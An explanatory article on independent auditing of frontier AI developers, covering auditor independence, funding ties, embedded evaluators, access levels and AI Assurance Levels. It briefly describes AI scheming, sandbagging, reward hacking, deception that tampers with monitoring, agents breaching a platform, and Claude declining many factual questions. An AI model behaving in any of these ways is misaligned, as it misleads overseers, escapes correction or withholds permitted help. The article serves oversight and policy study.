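# Independent Audits of AI Models and Public Risk Indices

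## What is an independent AI audit, and what is a public risk index?

In an independent AI audit, a body with no stake in the result checks an AI model, the product around it or the company behind it against stated claims or criteria. A public risk index is a publicly available set of scores, grades or ranks that compares many models or companies by one method. Both exist because most people who rely on AI models can see very little of how companies build, test and guard them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. It proposes an approach used in older industries such as finance, where an independent auditor examines a company's private books and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

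### The terms

A developer trains a model and offers it to others, while a deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product, service or work. One company can be both, as when a developer runs a chatbot on its own model. Most of the argument about audits concerns developers of "frontier" models, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They focus on developers because an improvement by the developer reaches every product that other companies build on its model.

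An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit also compares the result with a claim or standard. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process against transparent criteria, and the agency reserves the term for independent evaluations. A researcher who measures how often a model writes working malware has evaluated it. The work becomes an audit when an independent body compares that measurement with a developer's claim that its filters stop such requests, or with a standard for how many failures are tolerable. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has had to correct people who took it for an auditor. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything".

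Certification is narrower than an audit. The certifier confirms that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements, and the buyer gets a yes or a no. Developers already hold such certificates for information security. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thinks nobody can yet issue a credible one for a model's safety, because the science is too young for independent evaluations to give confident assurance that a system is safe. *Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that people use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" so interchangeably that the terms may lose their meaning. When a press release mentions an "audit", it helps to check what the auditor assessed and against what standard. Audits also vary in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence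 an audit deserves.

Checks also differ by who makes them. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself. Its staff can see nearly everything, and NTIA judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at that time. But a company may be lenient with itself, and its safety staff may come under pressure to sign off before a launch date. David Duvenaud, who formerly led an evaluations team at the developer Anthropic, said in Vennavally-Rao's *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (2026) that companies should not be "grading their own homework". An internal audit department that reports directly to the board reduces the problem, but its audits are still first-party checks.

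The line between second and third parties is less settled. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classes evaluators under contract to the developer as second parties, separate from third-party researchers. By that definition, nearly every audit a developer commissions would be second-party. Most writers in 2026 count an evaluator as a third party if it is independent, even if it works under contract. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a coalition of testing groups, treats an organization as independent if no frontier developer owns or governs it, it has no other significant business with one, and none of its pay depends on its findings. This definition is more useful to a buyer, but it requires the buyer to look up the evaluator's ownership and finances.

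An index is broader than an audit. An auditor may spend months on one company and read documents that no other outsider has seen. The maker of an index has to treat, say, a dozen companies alike, and so tends to rely on what they have all made public or on tests that anyone can run. Brundage and colleagues caution that such public evidence rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders cannot tell from it whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. An index therefore makes companies easy to compare but examines each in less depth. Its weights also determine whose concerns count most.

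### Model, system and organisation

Auditors can examine a model, a system or an organisation, and much confusion about AI audits comes from mistaking a finding about one for a finding about another. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The system is everything around the model that makes a working product, including instructions, filters, data sources, tools, access controls and logs. The organisation is the company itself, including its rules on who may approve or stop a release and what happens after an incident.

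Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compared checks at these three levels in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They wrote for a developer's internal auditors, but an outside auditor examines the same three objects. Their ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements.

| Object of the check | What the auditor examines | How fast the findings go stale | Cost |
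|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities; reliability of the classifiers that block harmful output | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium |
| Organisation | Decision rights, release approval, escalation, board oversight | Slowly | Low |

Findings about models go out of date fastest because attackers keep finding new ways past a model's refusals and developers keep changing the model. Boards and committees rarely change. Sources draw the boundaries between levels somewhat differently. Gomez and colleagues place classifiers, the filters that screen a model's output, at the model level, while under NTIA's definitions a filter outside the model would belong to the system.

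A bank might want a chatbot to answer customers' questions about cards, fees and loans. It would buy access to a developer's model, write instructions for it, connect it to the price list and let it look up balances.

Suppose the bank starts with a check of the model, in which testers put the bare model through a set of questions and attacks. The bank would learn how often that version got facts wrong on those questions, and perhaps how readily it helped a fraudster write a convincing letter. The bank still wouldn't know whether the chatbot will quote the right overdraft fee, because that depends on the price list and the instructions, which the testers didn't have. A good result on tests about biological weapons would be welcome but would have almost no bearing on this purchase.

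A check of the system comes closer to what the bank needs, but two systems are involved, the developer's and the chatbot that the bank builds. An auditor who examines the developer's access controls, logs and incident response can give the bank reason to think that customers' messages are safe on the developer's servers. The security certificates that developers commonly show customers, such as those based on ISO standards or the SOC 2 framework for handling customer data, cover part of what such an auditor would examine. An audit of the developer can't show whether one customer can talk the chatbot into revealing another's balance, or whether the chatbot hands over to a human when someone reports a stolen card, because the chatbot did not exist when the auditor did the work. Brundage and colleagues leave companies that only deploy models out of their proposal, and say that sound risk management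 will also need assessments of deployments. NTIA likewise listed fitness for purpose in the "intended, likely, or actual deployment context" first among its questions for an audit. The bank therefore needs to test its chatbot or pay someone else to do so.

The bank would learn from a check of the organisation whether the developer follows its own safety policy, whether anyone there has the authority to hold back a release, and whether news of an incident reaches senior management. This may be the most valuable of the three checks for a contract that runs several years, because the bank will be using models that the developer has not yet built. But a well-governed company can still sell a model that is bad at explaining mortgages. The bank may also be unable to find such a check. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance covered company-wide governance.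 The existing assurance consisted of evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards, plus the security certificates.

The bank must avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which means examining a part, such as the model in isolation, and drawing a conclusion about the whole. This error can make a developer look worse or better than it is. A model that gives dangerous answers when tested on its own may sit behind filters that catch them. The company may also have servers that are easy to steal from, even if its model passes every test. Harm can also come from a model that the developer uses only internally, which no test of public products would reveal.

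An index would help the bank at an earlier stage. If the bank is considering ten developers, a table that grades them all by one method is an easy way to narrow the list to three. The index is a poor basis for the final choice, because the bank cares mostly about wrong answers and leaked data, and its makers may have given more weight to weapons or to loss of control over future models.

The bank needs a scoped verdict, which is a conclusion that holds only for a named model version, configuration, use, risk, threshold and date. An example is "This version, with these instructions and tools, gave a wrong fee in fewer than one in 500 test conversations in November 2026," as opposed to "this model is safe." The verdict needs a date because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, a finding that was accurate at first can become misleading within days or weeks.

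### From outside testers to calls for mandatory audits

The first outside checks of frontier models examined only the model. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it brought in outside experts for red-teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws by attacking it. The experts did not approve the release and were not asked to. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks some 40 of them by name and adds that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". METR, then called ARC Evals, published an account of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on 17 March 2023. The practice did not spread as many people assumed. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, and that other evaluators also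 seemed to get little access before deployment.

Meanwhile, the US government was asking whether audits should become a regular institution. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, invited public comments and published its *AI Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024. The report treats accountability as a chain in which developers disclose information and independent evaluators examine it. Regulation, market pressure or legal liability then supplies consequences, without which an audit changes little.

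According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria, and whether the law should require them. Those in favour were tired of self-regulation. The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, argued that a company certifying itself generally proves only that it followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote. Sceptics expected box-ticking, capture by the industry and "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, thought that only the right incentives, together with enough independence and access for auditors, could guard against audit-washing.

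Much of this disagreement depends on which kind of audit people had in mind. An auditor who only verifies a developer's claims can use those claims as the criteria and start work immediately. NTIA set this as the minimum, saying audits should at least be able to validate what a company says about performance, limitations and governance controls. The drawback is that a developer who promises little passes easily. If the auditor is to judge whether a risk is low enough, somebody must first decide how low that is, and here the sceptics' objection still holds. NTIA did not wait for this to be settled before recommending compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems and applications, wherever regulators had the authority to require them.

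By 2026 the developers themselves were asking for something similar. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, modeled on aircraft safety, and for government power to block models that failed. Anthropic had previously campaigned for transparency laws because it thought rules written too early would miss the real risks, but Amodei now considered the risks clear enough to regulate. In September, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for such a federal mandate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicted that the bill would turn verification into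 a field of its own, with auditors, evaluators and eventually insurers.

The scope of audits had also grown well beyond having 40 experts attack one model. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September 2026, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among others, asked every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. They would examine the AI systems, any serious incidents, and the company's practices in training, deployment and oversight. In the same month, California's governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

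Demand for independent AI audits has grown faster than agreement on the criteria for them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, found in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for completing the audits. The companies' own minimum standards for their safety controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

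## Who audits AI models, and who chooses and pays the auditors?

The developers that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors can choose which ones. They can use a nonprofit evaluator, a government institute, a commercial firm or even a rival, but none of these can test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the developers or by vendors they select. That is nearly true of checks before release, but "entirely" slightly overstates it, since governments also test models and anyone can test a model once it is on sale.

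### The main kinds of auditor

Most of the bodies below carry out evaluations, and only part of their work is an audit in the strict sense.

| Kind | Examples | What they mostly check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI | Dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour, safeguards | Mainly donors and foundations |
| Government institute | UK AISI, US CAISI | Capabilities that bear on national security, safeguards | Taxpayers |
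| Commercial tester or assurance firm | Irregular, Accenture, Schellman | Hacking ability, safeguards, management processes | Mainly the developer |
| Rival developer | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | How the other company's models behave | Each company bears its own costs |

Nonprofits do much of the testing for the most extreme risks. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly subverting its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, and FAR.AI tests safeguards by attacking them. Nonprofit and commercial work can overlap, as at Apollo, which also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

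METR takes no compensation for its evaluations and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations and UK AISI, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. But METR does accept access to models and "significant free tokens" (the units of text by which developers bill their customers), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes adds in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that several companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them. A group that relies on free tokens for its daily work would have to pay for them if a developer cut it off, so free access creates a weaker form of the financial dependence that a fee would.

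Government institutes do not depend on audit fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit could hardly obtain. The British institute tests models and safeguards by agreement with developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But governments also have a stake in the success of their own AI industries. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre CAISI in June 2025, it also told the centre to help guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad.

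The commercial firms do very different kinds of work. Irregular, a security company backed by venture capital, tests how well models can attack computer networks. Schellman is an assurance firm that certifies management processes. In January 2025 Anthropic announced a certificate from Schellman under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers Anthropic's procedures, not any particular model. Accenture, the consulting company, entered the field in September 2026 and is discussed below.

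AI companies can also audit their rivals' models, since they have the expertise and little reason to be lenient. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's public models, and both published the results that August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could test the models themselves. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude models did, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most measures. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a factual accuracy test, while its own reasoning models answered more questions but got more wrong.

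Neither company had to pay the other, and each published findings unwelcome to the other. The design still had weaknesses. A company has usually tuned its models with its own tests in mind, so they should do better on those tests than another company's models. Two companies that report on each other could also tacitly agree to go easy on each other, although the 2025 reports don't read as if they did. The arrangement also depends on competitors wanting to continue it.

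Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote standards for audits of frontier developers. He is also the lead author of the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. AVERI doesn't carry out audits, so it doesn't have to grade companies on a scale it helped to design, though it would like the market for audits to grow.

### Ties that can bend a finding

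An auditor paid by a developer knows that the developer can hire someone more agreeable next year. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is the largest arrangement of this kind so far. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better and that it was paying directly because neither was available yet.

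Accenture could survive a break with Anthropic, which may make it harder to pressure than a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. But on a plain reading, it fails the AI Evaluator Forum's independence test because it has other significant business with Anthropic.

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest than fees, because an auditor who owns part of a company loses money when the findings are bad. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate. But a donor's money can create a similar conflict indirectly. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the funder's next $40 billion a year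 depended on two stock-market listings. The connection is weak, since nobody cancels a grant because one critical report moved a share price. It probably affects individual findings less than the whole field's willingness to criticize the industry that made its donors rich.

METR lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, and developers took part in 12 of them. The other three cover models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator can choose such models freely, but it needs an invitation from the developer to evaluate an unreleased model.

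Even a government may not be able to get an AI model audited. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September. The refusal raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. On the day of the report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Semafor did not report a reason for the refusal, and it would be unfair to assume that Anthropic was avoiding a hard test, but Anthropic did decide which of the two institutes got access.

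People also move between AI developers and evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) checked the websites of the AI Evaluator Forum's members and repeatedly found the same names. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. None of this is improper in itself. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned at a frontier developer.

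The rules for handling such moves seem limited, though. The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out the conditions under which independent evaluators should work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who regards the evaluators as already captured, but lawmakers took the employment gap seriously in accounting. Under US law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, does include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols.

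Friendships between auditors and AI company employees are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, and suspects that METR's staff could not meet that standard.

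The clearest evidence that dependence on developers affects an auditor's work comes from an unpaid assessment by METR. In early 2026, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside four large developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships with the companies shaped the process. It let companies withdraw silently, set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, and in some cases dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosure of these concessions makes it unlikely that it was set on pleasing the companies. A ban on fees would not have prevented the concessions, because METR made them to protect its access.

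### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

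Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The objection seems right about authority. An embedded evaluator without authority may still be useful if its departure would be public and embarrass the company, but that depends on the terms under which it can speak publicly.

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter tried to set such terms before developers embedded the first evaluators. Besides independence, they asked each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them publish where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff. They also wanted evaluators to be able to go straight to the board, and to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. To guard against retaliation,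 they asked for protection from punitive lawsuits and for funding that evaluators could count on after an unflattering report. Several signatories lead or work for organisations that would supply the embedded evaluators, so the letter is partly one side's opening position in a negotiation. But most of the terms would protect readers of the findings as much as the evaluators.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access, that SecureBio and Accenture were also evaluators, and that it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Using three organisations with different specialities partly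 meets the Forum's wish for several viewpoints. However, six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and Gyges had complained about METR's staffing before they arrived.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks are narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the terms as "scoped rules of access". Transluce's staff have six weeks on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes their job as reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating at the task).

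Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. By 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which gives that conclusion some support. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The public knows this because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken a vague final report for a reassuring one.

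### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for their clients

Nobody has run an experiment on who should pay AI auditors, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state regulator changed that arrangement for about half of 473 plants and left it in place for the rest.

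For the treated plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true share was 59%. Their readings bunched just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

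The central lesson probably carries over to AI, but the size of the effect may not. The same professionals reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone would check their work, and nothing suggests that AI evaluators are immune to this. But Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers, while the worry about AI evaluators is mostly about subtler choices, such as which test to run, which redaction to fight and which awkward sentence to leave out. A fix that reduces made-up readings might have less effect on these choices.

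The re-checks also relied on conditions that AI auditing lacks. A technician can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two competent teams testing the same AI model can get different results because they gave it different tools or instructions, and most risks have no agreed limit to compare the results with. The regulator behind the plant audits could also penalise the plants, which had to let it in. Finally, there were hundreds of plants, whereas there are perhaps half a dozen frontier AI developers and not many more qualified evaluators. The same developers and evaluators will deal with each other repeatedly, so an evaluator assigned to OpenAI by lottery this year may still hope to be welcomed back, or hired, the year after.

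The researchers tested the lottery, the central fee and the re-checks together, so they can't say how much the lottery would have done alone. A reformer who adopts just one of these can't expect the 80%.

### A clearinghouse, or experts the company picks

In a Federation of American Scientists memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh propose bringing two of Gujarat's three changes to AI. They want Congress to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to finance them, and act as a neutral go-between by assigning them to audits. They prefer this to testing by a federal agency because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to erode agencies' neutrality and expertise.

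The plan deals well with fees and selection. An auditor who gets the next assignment from the clearinghouse has much less reason to please the current client. The plan would also help newcomers, who need a developer's goodwill to get a chance to prove their ability. The four recommendations do not include a programme of re-checks, although the clearinghouse could include one in its oversight of audit firms.

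The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fee structure is opt-in. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor, or expects to, could leave or never join, and the auditors would know this. The fear of losing access that METR described would then shift from the single evaluator to the clearinghouse, which would depend on keeping its largest payers. Accreditation would also be difficult because the clearinghouse would have to set benchmarks without an agreed standard for a rigorous audit. The political pressure that Garcia and Siegel Singh fear for federal agencies could also affect a clearinghouse under direct government oversight.

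The developers' case for choosing their own experts rests mainly on skill. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, presents outside assessment as a supplement to a developer's internal work that can confirm its results and add specialist knowledge it lacks. For those purposes, it makes sense for the developer to choose the assessor. A developer worried about viruses wants a virologist who also understands language models, and random assignment might send a specialist in network security. Anthropic lists expertise ahead of independence in what an evaluator needs. That expertise includes understanding how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The other argument is secrecy, because some of what evaluators see would help criminals or competitors, and giving more firms access creates more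 chances for it to leak.

These are good reasons to restrict who may be an auditor, but weaker reasons to let the developer make the final choice. A clearinghouse could accredit auditors by speciality, require security clearance, and assign one of the handful who qualify. However, the industry does have a strong precedent for choosing its own auditors, which the memo itself holds up as a model. Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their own accountants, through a committee of independent directors, while a public board registers the accounting firms and inspects samples of their past audits. If AI evaluations were inspected in a similar way, a developer could still pick its own virologist, but that virologist would know that a second one might repeat some of the tests.

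## What can auditors see, and how much can their tests establish?

The developer decides what an auditor can see, no matter who chooses the auditor. Anthropic noted in September 2026 that no standards yet existed for what information embedded evaluators should have, so for now each evaluator has to negotiate access. How much access the auditors had matters a lot to anyone reading their conclusions, because each additional kind lets them answer a question they could otherwise only guess at.

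### From the public interface to the company's records

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help criminals break into computer networks. Auditors with "black-box" access see only what goes into the product and what comes out, through the same app or programming connection that customers use. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had no more than this at the end of 2025. With this access, auditors can check whether the product currently refuses an ordinary customer or a persistent attacker. But when it refuses, they often can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer, so they don't know how dangerous the model would be in the hands of someone who got past the filter.

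To find out what a model could do for a criminal if every safeguard failed, auditors need a version with fewer safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters for them or lend them a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. This matters in practice because a thief who copied the model could run it without the developer's filters.

Even without safeguards, a model may perform below its real ability. The auditors may not have found the right way to ask, or the model may be deliberately holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. To investigate, auditors need some access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the values inside it as it answers). They can train the model a little further on the task to see how much ability was already there, and look in the activations for signs that it is holding back. Partial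 access of this kind is called "grey-box", and full access is called "white-box".

To see how a model changed during training, auditors need checkpoints, which are copies the developer saved along the way, as well as the finished weights. If an early checkpoint lied to testers and the final model doesn't, training may have made the model more honest, or it may have taught it which answers testers like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that this is hard to tell from the alignment benchmarks companies report, which are meant to measure whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Auditors have a better chance of telling if they can run fresh tests on each checkpoint, particularly if the improvement appeared just when the developer began training on similar tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a method for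 analysing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

Auditors can't learn from studying one model, however closely, whether the developer has a second, more dangerous one. To find out, they need access to company records and staff. Records of how the company used its computing power may reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Auditors can learn from decision logs and interviews whether the people who were supposed to approve a release did so, and whether staff cut corners in ways that no policy document would reveal.

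Developers don't have to grant access in this order. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether its argument is coherent, but they have to take its facts on trust.

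### Protecting the secrets of both sides

Developers fear leaks to criminals and competitors, and laws may restrict who can see some of the material. A developer may also worry about sharing an auditor with a rival. METR, for example, now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass the test, which then loses most of its value.

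Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments that prevent the auditor from taking the model and the developer from watching or influencing the tests. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried a similar approach with Anthropic and UK AISI, using protected areas of Nvidia chips. The trials covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for a frontier model.

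Simpler methods exist in other industries. Companies considering a merger let a "clean team" read confidential files and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An AI developer could likewise have auditors work on its premises with monitored laptops, or divide the job so that no single auditor sees everything. The auditors would also sign confidentiality agreements, with penalties for leaks.

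Leaks from auditors are a real risk. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

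Outside testing in 2026 also caused incidents on real systems that were not part of the tests. METR said in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in a verdict, whether good or bad. An auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The main divide is between AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, which can catch mistakes and sloppiness, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits, which are meant to catch companies that lie.

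At AAL-1, or limited assurance, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of the model, switch off some of the filters, and read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They interview some key staff and receive a limited set of documents. This should reveal dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps in the company's paperwork. The auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, a policy that exists only on paper, or a system that nobody told them about. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields wouldn't call this an audit.

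AAL-2, or moderate assurance, covers company practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors get grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, and the company's full safety case (its structured argument that a system is safe enough). They interview people from several departments, repeat a sample of the company's own tests, and check that the model they are examining is the one customers get. They have a fair chance of catching a company that reports only its best results or skips its own release checks. Some doubt remains because they assume that whatever they didn't sample looks similar and that the company isn't deceiving them.

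At AAL-3, or high assurance, auditors can examine any model, process or decision. They monitor training runs and deployments continuously, and someone other than the company has to pay them. They should detect most concealment, including any major training run the company failed to disclose. They could still miss a very sophisticated deception, such as one that tampered with the monitoring itself. A reader who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat shouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

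Borrowing from arms control, Brundage and colleagues imagine audits at AAL-4, or very high assurance, verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, test samples of the hardware for tampering, destroying some in the process, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The remaining risk is that someone invents a completely new method of evasion or finds an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography.

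| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Early pilots already done |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

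Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because it was the best that anyone had achieved when they wrote. They consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first examples. Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of two of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the argument.

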